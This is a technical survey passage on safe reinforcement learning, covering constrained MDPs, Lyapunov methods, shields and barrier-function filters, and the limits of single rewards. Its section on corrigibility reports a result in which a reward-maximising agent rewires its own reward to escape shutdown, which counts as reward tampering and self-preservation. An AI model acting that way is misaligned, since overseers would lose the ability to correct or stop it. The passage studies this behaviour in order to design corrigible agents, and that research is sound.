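Most algorithms for constrained MDPs adjust the policy and the multiplier together. These primal-dual methods are popular because they are easy to implement, and Safe RLHF applies the same idea to language models. But Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual proofs concern the average of all the policies produced during training. To use this average, an engineer has to store every policy and pick one at random for each run.

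At the junction, such an algorithm can alternate between policies that almost always take the shortcut and policies that almost always take the road. Picking one of these policies at random for each run gives a fall rate of about 5%. But an engineer who keeps only the last policy, as most do, may end up with one that falls in nearly 10% of runs. Lu and colleagues show this kind of oscillation in a similar constrained problem with two actions.

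Szepesvári attributes the oscillation to how fast the policy and the multiplier change relative to each other. Many algorithms let the policy adapt fully to each value of a slowly changing multiplier, so the policy jumps from one extreme to the other whenever the multiplier crosses the critical value. In his simulation of a problem with two actions, the policy settled when the multiplier changed faster than the policy. As of 2020, he had not seen a complete proof that this works in general.

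Newer algorithms often add an entropy bonus, which makes the optimal policy unique for each multiplier. With a bonus of weight 1 at the junction, the probability of taking the shortcut falls smoothly as λ rises:

P(shortcut) = 1/(1 + exp(0.1λ − 2.2))

The right multiplier now depends on the limit. It is about 8 for an 8% limit on falls, 22 for 5% and 36 for 2%, and each gives a policy whose fall rate exactly equals the limit. A smaller bonus requires a more precise multiplier. At a bonus weight of 0.01, all limits between 2% and 8% correspond to multipliers between 21.86 and 22.14. In longer tasks, a large bonus favours random actions even where they only reduce the reward.

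Lu and colleagues prove guarantees for the last policy that algorithms of this kind produce. Among their methods that update the policy and the multiplier together, the fastest needs a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error in both the reward and the constraints. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many steps. Many earlier results assumed that a run could start in any state. One that did not make this assumption applied only to tasks of fixed length, and its number of steps grew as 1/ε^10, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many.

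These results remove the need to store old policies, but the last policy can still exceed the limit by ε. A designer who can't accept any excess can train with a limit stricter by ε, if some policy can meet it. The limit still applies to expected cost. The theorems cover small problems and a simple class of policies with linear features.

### Keeping every policy within the limit during training

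An agent can also break the limit many times before it reaches its final policy. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that keeps every new policy within the limit. Its Lyapunov function bounds expected future cost, whereas the Lyapunov functions in the previous section measured distance from a target.

The method needs a safe policy to begin with, such as a cautious controller written by hand. Let D be the expected discounted cost of this baseline policy from the start of a run, and d the limit. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, describe the usual choice of function, which adds the unused part of the limit to the baseline's remaining cost:

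L(s) = expected cost from s under the baseline + (d − D)

At the start of a run, L equals d. A new policy is acceptable if, in every state,

cost in s + γ × expected L(s′) ≤ L(s)

This is enough because applying the inequality to L(s′), and then to each later state, turns the left side into the expected discounted cost of the whole run. That cost is therefore at most L at the start, which is d. This replaces a limit on the whole run with a condition on each state, which an algorithm can check much more easily.

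The condition can be very restrictive because it lets the agent's choice in any one state add at most (1 − γ)(d − D) to its expected cost. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot, which initially always takes the road, meets the junction only once, at the start of a long run. The first update can then raise the probability of taking the shortcut to at most 0.5%. If each new policy becomes the next baseline, the probability reaches 32% after 100 updates and approaches but never exceeds 50%.

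Chow and colleagues prove that their method always returns a policy within the limit, and that this policy is optimal under certain technical assumptions. Other choices of L could allow larger changes, but Sikchi and colleagues explain that finding one that is sure to permit the optimal policy generally requires already knowing that policy.

The proof also requires accurate cost estimates, which an agent has to learn from experience. Sikchi and colleagues tested several methods on 12 simulated robot tasks and measured the share of policies used during training that broke the limit. Depending on the task, this share ranged from 34% to 90% for a standard Lagrangian method and from 0% to 98% for their own implementation of a later version of Chow and colleagues' method. The latter had no violations on four tasks, all involving a four-legged robot that earned less than 1% of an unconstrained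 agent's reward.

Sikchi and colleagues' method adds a barrier term that grows as a new policy approaches the per-state limit, which leaves some room for errors in the estimates. On 11 of the tasks, at most 4% of its policies were unsafe. On the remaining task, 34% were unsafe, but even an agent trained only to reduce the safety cost had failed to find a safe policy there. The safety margin often reduced the reward. On one navigation task, the method earned 48% of the unconstrained agent's reward and 4% of its policies were unsafe, while the Lagrangian method earned 83% and 48% of its policies were unsafe.

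## The case for enforcing safety outside the reward

A failure penalty of 23 keeps an optimal robot off the shortcut, but not one that has just started learning. A limit on expected cost fails if the agent's cost estimates are wrong. Many engineers therefore argue that a hard guarantee should not depend on the agent's reward or training. They place a safety filter between the agent and its motors. The filter checks each action the agent proposes against a model of the system and either lets it through or replaces it.

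At the junction, the filter only has to remove the shortcut. The robot then never falls, even on its first run. Without the filter, an untrained robot choosing at random would fall about 50 times in 1,000 runs. To design the filter, the designer has to know that the shortcut can lead to a fall, but not how likely a fall is. The size of the penalty needed, by contrast, depends on that probability.

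### Forbidding actions in a discrete model

In discrete models, engineers call the filter a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute one before training from a specification of what must never happen and an abstraction of the environment. The abstraction lists what might happen after each action. It can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that could really happen.

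One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, if the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, but nobody knows in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always produces the worst outcome on the list. It starts with all states that do not violate the specification. It then removes every state in which each available action could lead to a violation or to a state already removed, and repeats this until no more states need to be removed. The remaining states are the viability kernel for a worst-case environment. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this set.

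For the tank, the game has 602 states and the computation takes less than a second. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres in that time. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Checking works even for an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, a violation would be possible after that action whatever the agent did next.

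### Changing an action as little as possible

Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, so a filter can't list the allowed ones. A control barrier function h, which is non-negative on the safe set, turns the requirement into one inequality. In continuous time it is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

so h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. In many models of robots and vehicles, the rate of change of h depends linearly on the input u. The filter can then find the permitted input closest to the agent's proposal by solving

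minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

This is a quadratic programme, which a computer can solve hundreds of times a second. If the agent's proposal already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, prove that a controller keeps the system in the safe set if it always satisfies the inequality and varies smoothly enough with the state. They apply the method to a cruise control that must keep a car at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, so h is the distance between the cars minus 1.8 times the following car's speed.

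Suppose α is 0.5 per second and a car travelling at 22 metres per second comes up behind one travelling at a steady 10. At a distance of 150 metres, h is about 110, and the inequality allows far more acceleration than any car can produce. At 60 metres, h is 20.4, and the car must slow by at least 1 metre per second every second. If the agent proposes to accelerate, the filter brakes at this minimum rate instead.

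In the controller that Ames and colleagues built, the barrier inequality is a hard constraint, and the desired speed is a soft constraint that the programme may relax. In simulation, the car held its set speed on a clear road and slowed to match the car in front when necessary.

### Handing over to a backup controller

Barrier functions are hard to find for complicated systems, but an engineer may still know a manoeuvre that makes the system safe, such as braking to a stop. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three filters that rely on such a backup controller. The simplest, model predictive shielding, checks at short, regular intervals what would happen if the agent acted for one more interval and the backup controller then took over. If the simulated system stays safe and ends in a state that the backup controller can maintain forever, such as a standstill,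 the agent keeps control for that interval. Otherwise the backup controller takes over immediately.

The car from the earlier example is 30 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and needs 25 metres to stop. The agent's chosen action is to keep going. The filter runs its check every tenth of a second, during which the car covers 2 metres. At 30 metres the check succeeds, because the car would have 28 metres left when the backup controller took over. At 28 metres it succeeds again, with 26 metres left. At 26 metres it fails, because only 24 would remain, so the backup controller brakes and the car stops 1 metre from the wall.

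### A proof that holds for every policy

All these mechanisms rely on the same proof by induction in discrete time. Let K be a set of states that contains no failures. Suppose that, in every state in K, the filter carries out only actions whose possible next states all lie in K. If a run is in K at step t, it is also in K at step t + 1, whatever the agent proposed. A run that starts in K therefore stays in K forever and never fails.

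For a shield, K is the set of states left after the algorithm finishes removing states. For a barrier function, K is the set where h ≥ 0, and in continuous time the inequality on dh/dt serves as the induction step. For a backup controller, K contains the states from which the backup manoeuvre succeeds. The filter allows the agent's next proposal only if the check shows that the manoeuvre will still be possible afterwards. Otherwise, it starts the manoeuvre, which the previous check showed to be possible.

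This proof does not depend on the reward, the policy or the learning algorithm, so it holds for an untrained neural network and for a policy with a huge optimality gap. Even if a sign error gave the robot a reward of 1,000 for every fall, and the robot learned to seek out the shortcut, a filter that blocks the shortcut would still prevent every fall.

### What the filter has to know

The model must include everything that can happen. If water could flow into the tank at 3 litres per second instead of 2, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which could add 9 litres and make the tank overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee explicitly excludes such cases, because their construction counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent. A designer who can't predict the environment exactly therefore needs a reliable bound on disturbances, and a wider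 bound makes the filter more restrictive.

Such a bound may have to come from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each unknown transition probability, a range that contains the true value with high confidence, and its shield assumes the worst value in each range. To keep the probability of failure in a run below a limit, the shield tracks how much of the allowed probability the agent has left.

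Suppose the robot may fall in at most 5% of runs, and an engineer has watched 20 crossings of the shortcut without seeing a fall. If she sets the risk to zero, the shield always allows the shortcut, and the robot falls in 10% of runs. But the data only show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 14%. With the risk set to 14%, the shield lets the robot take the shortcut at most 36% of the time, so it falls in at most 3.6% of runs. With more data, the permitted share approaches 50%, the share the best policy uses under the 5% limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for every probability in the ranges. In their experiments, a shield based on single estimates sometimes violated the limit.

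Some researchers train the filter itself, so its guarantee depends on how well it has learned. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, train a function to evaluate actions without predicting their outcomes. They prove safety for a version that learns from an expert controller, if its error stays below a bound. They give no guarantee for a version trained by reinforcement learning, because its error could be arbitrarily large. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) also depends on a learned risk estimate, which is likely to be least accurate early in training, when the agent most needs protection.

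Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by training a filter structured as a quadratic programme, which lets them formally certify the finished filter. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that relies on a learned world model and adjusts to estimates of that model's errors. This filter improved safety in simulation and on hardware, but it only reacts to errors and has no formal guarantee.

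The filter must also recognise a dangerous action before the agent takes it. *Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025), for example, assumes that the robot knows where the obstacles are. A filter also has to catch actions that cause no failure now but lead out of the viability kernel. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. It proposes extending filters to generative AI, where the system would have to foresee how its words would affect a user.

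Finally, every state in K must have at least one permitted action. A shield meets this condition by construction, because the algorithm removes any state without one, but a quadratic programme may not meet it. If the car in the cruise control example were only 39.6 metres behind the other, h would be zero and the car would have to slow by 6.7 metres per second every second. This may be impossible on a wet road, and then no input satisfies both the barrier inequality and the limits of the brakes. Ames and colleagues therefore designed further barrier functions that account for limited braking, so the car starts to slow down earlier. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for identifying in advance where such conflicts can arise, but only for linear systems.

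If the road at the junction also carried a 1% risk of a fall, a strict filter would block both routes, and the robot would have to stay where it is unless the designer accepted some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on a grid where the agent can slip into lava. The shielded agents had only a few accidents, while an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training. But a threshold for each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, because small risks add up over many steps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by giving the whole run a single risk budget.

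### "Never" but not "eventually"

A filter can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite moment. An overflow happens at a particular step, so a filter can enforce "never overflow" by blocking the actions that lead to it. However long a robot has done nothing, it could still set off on the next step, so no single action breaks the rule "eventually reach the goal" and a filter cannot enforce it. A robot can obey a ban on falls or collisions by standing still forever and never doing its task.

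Safety filters can prevent a system from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a goal behind a round pillar. A barrier filter removes the part of its velocity that points towards the pillar, and because the robot has no sideways velocity, it stops. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that some of these stopping points are stable, so a small push does not free the system. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also describes systems that circle forever or drift away without limit.

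Progress therefore has to come from the agent or from an additional requirement. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds stability conditions to a filter that plans ahead, and shows in a driver-assistance example that the filter can then also guide the car back to a reference path. A designer can also set a deadline, such as "reach the goal within 100 steps". A filter can enforce this rule because a violation occurs at step 100. But the filter then needs a way to reach the goal in time from every state it allows, so the designer has to solve much of the task in advance.

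### What a filter costs in performance

Critics of filters object that blocking actions hinders learning and lowers the reward the agent can reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, reply with a theorem about filters that are "sufficiently permissive". In the theorem, this means a perfect filter, which blocks an action if and only if the action could take the system out of the largest safe set that any controller can maintain. The filter must not change over time, rewards must be bounded, and every run must start in the safe set. Oh and colleagues then prove that:

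- the system never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the learning algorithm
- an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the filter in place, if its usual conditions still hold
- a policy within ε of the best return in the filtered environment is also, when run through the filter, within ε of the best policy that never fails

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, which makes the whole an ordinary MDP. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes a in state s, and Q(s, a) for the value of carrying out a and then acting optimally and safely. Then

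max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

because the filter lets every safe action through and turns every other action into a safe one. The Bellman equation with the filter is therefore the same as the equation for the best safe policy.

The theorem compares the agent only with policies that never fail. At the junction, a perfect filter lets the robot earn 5, compared with 6.1 under a 5% limit on falls. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar experimental results. Shields made learning much safer but could reduce the reward where risky behaviour increased it.

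A filter that blocks more than necessary is just as safe but may rule out the best safe policy. If a car's filter is designed for brakes half as strong as the real ones, it reserves 50 metres instead of 25 for stopping from 20 metres per second. Kim and colleagues simulated a more serious case, in which a robot had to get down a hallway while a faster obstacle repeatedly swept through it. The robot's backup manoeuvre was to hide in a side pocket. With model predictive shielding, the robot stayed safe but kept returning to the pocket and never reached the goal. It did reach the goal with a filter called gatekeeper, which also checks whether the robot could switch to its backup later. The agent kept control in 87.5% of steps with gatekeeper, compared with 55.3% with model predictive shielding.

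Perfect filters are also hard to compute. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables. Their simulated robot tasks had 40 and 72 observed variables, so they tested two approximations based on a learned backup controller. One filter simulated the backup manoeuvre before each action and let the agent act only if the robot could reach a known safe state. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The other filter used a learned estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than agents without a filter. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. The theorem does not explain these rewards, because neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense.

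The choice of replacement action can affect an agent that keeps proposing unsafe actions, even though it does not affect the optimum in the theorem. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that shields often pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback. Their shield predicts a few steps ahead and picks the safe action with the best predicted outcome, which improved performance on grid tasks without weakening the guarantee.

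### Removing the filter after training

An agent trained with a filter may never learn to be safe by itself. If the filter at the junction turns every attempt to take the shortcut into a trip along the road, both choices earn a reward of 5, so training doesn't teach the agent to prefer the road. If an engineer later removes the filter, the agent may take the shortcut. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the shield to stay active after training. Punishing the agent for each blocked proposal discourages unsafe actions, but they note that the final policy may still contain some.

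Guerrier and colleagues showed this problem using a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. An agent trained with a barrier filter reached the goal reliably, but without the filter it drove straight through the obstacle. Its learned value function assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle. Another agent had no filter but lost reward when it departed from what the filter would have suggested. It learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle, though this was only one way to write such a reward. The best results without a filter came from gradually reducing the filter's influence during training, but this gives up the filter's safety guarantee before training ends.

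In *CBF-RL* (2025), agents trained with only a filter also did much worse when it was removed, while agents trained with both a filter and a barrier term in the reward could still reach their goal without the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead keeps the same filter in training and deployment, so that the agent learns to avoid unnecessary interventions.

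## Which safety properties a single reward can express

An agent that must stay safe after its filter is gone can only get the safety requirement from its reward. A reward can express some requirements. At the junction, for example, a failure penalty can express "never fall". For others, such as a 5% limit on falls, no fixed reward picks out the best policy. Researchers disagree about how many of the requirements people care about are like the 5% limit.

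### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that a single reward can capture any goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by treating a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if the goal's owner prefers the histories it produces at every length beyond some point. They prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when these preferences satisfy five axioms.

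The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Any two options must be comparable (completeness). If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C (transitivity), and some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, must not change which one is preferred (independence). When preferences meet these conditions, we can assign every history a number, its utility, so that the option with the higher average utility is always preferred.

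The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. If the same event t comes before two possible futures, the strength of the preference between them must be multiplied by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of t followed by a history h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the return from the first section, except that the discount factor may differ from one event to the next. If only the first four axioms hold, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history.

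A limit on average falls violates independence. Suppose the robot's owner prefers any policy within the 5% limit to any policy outside it, and otherwise prefers the higher reward. The owner then prefers tossing a coin at the junction, which earns 6.1, to always taking the shortcut, which breaks the limit. Mixing each policy half and half with always taking the road reverses this preference. The first mixture takes the shortcut a quarter of the time and earns 5.55, while the second takes it half the time, earns 6.1 and falls in exactly 5% of runs, which is within the limit.

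Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constrained MDP violates continuity. They conclude that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of a goal. A critic can instead conclude that the axioms exclude some ordinary goals.

A limit on falls in each run violates the fifth axiom instead. An owner who accepts one fall per run prefers the shortcut before the first fall and the road after it. The fall reverses the owner's preference, but under the axiom an event can only weaken a preference or leave it unchanged.

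### Tasks as sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who already knows which behaviour she wants. She can state the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies or a partial ordering of trajectories. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal under it and every other policy is strictly worse. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. For each of the three kinds of task, the paper gives cases that no Markov reward can express.

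In the simplest interesting case, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and the acceptable policies are exactly those that act differently in the two states. For example, suppose a maintenance robot goes back and forth between two generators and can leave each one on or off. If both are on, the circuit overloads, and if both are off, the building goes dark. The state records only which generator the robot is at. Let a and b be the total discounted reward for always leaving the first generator on or off, and c and d the same for the second. The four policies have these returns:

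| First generator | Second generator | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | a + d | Yes |
| Off | On | b + c | Yes |
| On | On | a + c | No |
| Off | Off | b + d | No |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones, and any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes all four optimal. Bowling and colleagues reply that this task violates their fifth axiom, because the robot's action at the first generator reverses which action is preferred at the second.

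Tasks that no single reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

However, a designer can find out whether a suitable reward exists. The paper gives an algorithm, based on linear programming, that returns such a reward or reports that there is none, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The paper tests it on a standard grid task with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious, choosing only safe moves next to the fire and relying on slips to make progress. An agent trained with the computed reward quickly learned one of them.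 Agents trained with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire ended up with policies that did not quite match either one.

The algorithm needs a model of the environment, and its answer for one environment may not hold in another. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### Worst cases, risk and what an agent could do

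A stricter test is whether a reward ranks all policies, not just the best ones, in the same order as the task does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use this test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. They prove that a single reward can match the ranking of a task with several objectives only if the task is equivalent to maximising a fixed weighted sum of those objectives.

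A single reward therefore cannot express the goal of protecting whichever group is worst off. Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a route on which its passenger is safe with probability 0.99 and bystanders with probability 0.90, or a route on which these figures are reversed. The worse-off group is safe with probability 0.90 on either route, but choosing the route by coin toss makes both groups safe with probability 0.945. Under a single reward, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the two routes, so it can never be higher than both.

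A Markov reward can also fail to express risk aversion, for a different reason. Economists usually model risk aversion with a utility that rises ever more slowly with the total, such as its square root. Suppose a robot is collecting fuel for a remote station and can bring either 5 litres for certain or 11 litres with probability one half and otherwise nothing. If the station has no fuel, the sure option has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66. If the station already has 100 litres, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.27 against 10.25. But if the state does not include the amount of fuel, the same option must be better in both cases under a Markov reward.

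Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. No Markov reward therefore has a return equal to the square root of another reward's return. The theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, but a designer has more freedom where most of them are impossible. At the junction, where a run ends after one decision, she can give each outcome any value.

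Other safety requirements, such as "always be able to return to the start", concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. In a known cave, a designer can find the ledges that a robot can jump down but not climb, and penalise jumping off them. If a rockfall then makes another passage one-way, the reward doesn't penalise entering it, though the instruction hasn't changed. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each environment but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward works in all environments.

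Staying inside the viability kernel is also a requirement about what remains possible, but a failure penalty can enforce it because any system that leaves the kernel eventually fails. By contrast, a robot that can no longer return may never try to, so its history may contain no event to penalise.

Some goals need a reward that changes as the agent learns. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study goals that are convex functions of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Examples include constrained MDPs and imitating a trusted driver. Suppose the driver takes the shortcut in 30% of runs, and the robot's loss is (x − 0.3)², where x is its own share. As with the 5% limit on falls, no fixed reward makes the right mixture the only best policy. They turn the problem into a game in which one player learns a policy and the other keeps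 adjusting the reward. Here, the reward for taking the shortcut can be 0.3 minus the robot's share so far. The robot then takes the shortcut whenever its share is below 30%, and its average share approaches 30%.

### Safety first, performance second

Many designers want to give safety strict priority, so that the agent first minimises the probability of failure and uses the task reward only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic ordering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives it from an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe option.

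This axiom is incompatible with continuity. Suppose the robot at the junction can also stay where it is for a reward of 0. Its owner prefers the road to staying, and staying to falling. Continuity then requires some gamble between the road and a fall to be as good as staying. But any gamble that includes a chance of a fall is worse than staying, and a gamble with no chance of a fall is the same as taking the road, which is better than staying. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that these preferences need a reward with two components, one for safety and one for the task, which the agent compares in that order.

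Dropping continuity has milder consequences than dropping independence. Lexicographic problems drop only continuity, and under a mild condition on discounting, they provably always have a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state. Constrained MDPs lack this property because they also violate independence.

A single reward with a large failure penalty can sometimes reproduce the lexicographic order. At the junction, a penalty above 22 puts the road first, and one above 72 also puts the shortcut below staying, which completes the order. This works for any finite set of policies, because there is a smallest non-zero difference in their failure probabilities. An undiscounted penalty is large enough if it exceeds the largest difference in return divided by that smallest difference. An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic memoryless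 policies, so a suitable penalty exists for them if their returns are finite. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment.

When policies can choose at random, their risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. With a penalty of 1,000, a policy that takes the shortcut once in a hundred runs and the road otherwise has a value of about 4.02, which is higher than the value of staying, even though the robot sometimes falls. With a larger penalty, a policy that takes the shortcut rarely enough still ranks above staying. The road is still the best policy, so the error affects only the ranking of the others. By the stricter test of Skalse and Abate, no single reward can express a lexicographic order unless the objectives are trivial, equivalent or exactly opposed.

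Probably few owners want strict priority. If the road carried a one-in-a-million risk of a fall and staying carried none, the robot would never leave the junction. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, which may be uncommon in practice. An agent that estimates risks from data will also rarely find two that are exactly equal, so the task reward would almost never affect its choice. Some algorithms therefore allow some slack in the first objective.

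### Ranked rewards for an agent that accepts shutdown

The most ambitious use of ranked rewards is to make agents corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) begins with an impossibility result. It covers environments where the agent earns no reward after shutting down, some catastrophic states earn a positive reward, and the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward. An agent that maximises its discounted return will rewire its reward as soon as it can, so Nayebi concludes that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in all such environments.

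Nayebi's alternative has five components, in order of priority: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent still maximises a single number, a weighted sum of the five, but that number now includes +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it. Nayebi also analyses a different environment, a game in which the agent can act, wait or switch itself off but cannot rewire its reward. The positive result therefore does not solve the problem behind the impossibility result.

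In this game, the proof relies on the same kind of gap as the penalty for a finite set of policies. If the task reward lies between −B and B, and the smallest non-zero penalty for an irreversible effect is c, then the weight on avoiding such effects must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, the factor is 200. If penalties could be arbitrarily small, no finite weight would be enough. When these conditions and similar ones for the higher components hold, every optimal policy for a single decision waits for approval and tells the truth.

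Over many steps, later rewards can outweigh the penalty for a violation now. Nayebi's theorem for this case requires each safety margin to exceed a bound on the total effect of later rewards. This bound is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor and the task's weight is multiplied by B. By Nayebi's calculation, choosing the weights can satisfy this requirement only for discount factors below 1/3 at best, and designers should otherwise clip the rewards.

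The discount factor γ must be even lower than 1/3. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is at most that component's own weight, and the three components above it all have larger weights, so the weights sum to more than four times its own. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9. With such a discount factor, a reward two steps away counts for little more than 1% of its value, so without clipping the theorem covers only agents that give little weight to future rewards.

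### Translating temporal logic into rewards

Engineers often write safety requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes whole runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They then look for a policy that maximises the probability that a run satisfies the formula. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked when a designer can turn a formula into a reward without knowing the transition probabilities. The translation preserves optimality if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula.

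With discounted rewards, no such translation exists even for "always stay safe" or "eventually reach the goal". Suppose the agent gets 1 for every step it stays safe, with a discount factor of 0.9. One action fails immediately with probability 0.1 and is otherwise safe for ever, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Another fails with probability 0.001 at each step, so it is certain to fail eventually. The agent still prefers it, because its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.999), or about 9.9.

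A discount factor above about 0.991 would correct this choice, but if the risk per step were one in a million, it would have to be above 0.99999. Alur and colleagues show that other discounted rewards have the same problem, even those that depend on the whole history. Nearly all of a discounted return comes from a finite number of initial steps, so a failure that usually happens later has almost no effect on it. They also describe a translation from earlier work that is correct for any LTL formula if the discount factor is high enough, but the required value depends on the unknown probabilities.

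The counterexamples do not contradict Massiani and colleagues' theorem about finite penalties. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment and a limit on the time to failure, but failures in the counterexamples can take arbitrarily long.

Averaging the reward over an endless run avoids discounting. If the agent gets 1 at every step until it first fails and 0 from then on, its expected long-run average equals the probability that it never fails. In the example, this is 0.9 for the first action and 0 for the second. Alur and colleagues proved that such translations preserve optimality for "always stay safe" and "eventually reach the goal", but left open whether one exists for every LTL formula.

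*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a long-run average reward can express these objectives if the reward can use a finite memory. To show why memory matters, the paper gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a reward gives the same long-run average to a car that visits once and then drives around elsewhere forever as to a car that drives around in that same place and never visits. A reward machine, which is a small automaton that tracks events and sets the reward accordingly, can distinguish the two. It needs three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, and gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

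Because of this exactness, nobody can say in advance how much experience the agent will need. Suppose a robot must stay safe for ever on one of two ledges, and one of them has a tiny chance of giving way at each step. That ledge will eventually give way, but for any number of trials fixed beforehand, the chance can be so small that the two ledges look the same. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for "always stay safe" after a number of mistakes that depends only on the size of the problem and the required accuracy. The 2024 paper gives an algorithm that finds an optimal policy in the limit, but by the same reasoning it cannot offer such a guarantee. Discounted returns do allow one because small errors in the probabilities change them only slightly, but this also makes them a poor match for a requirement to stay safe for ever.

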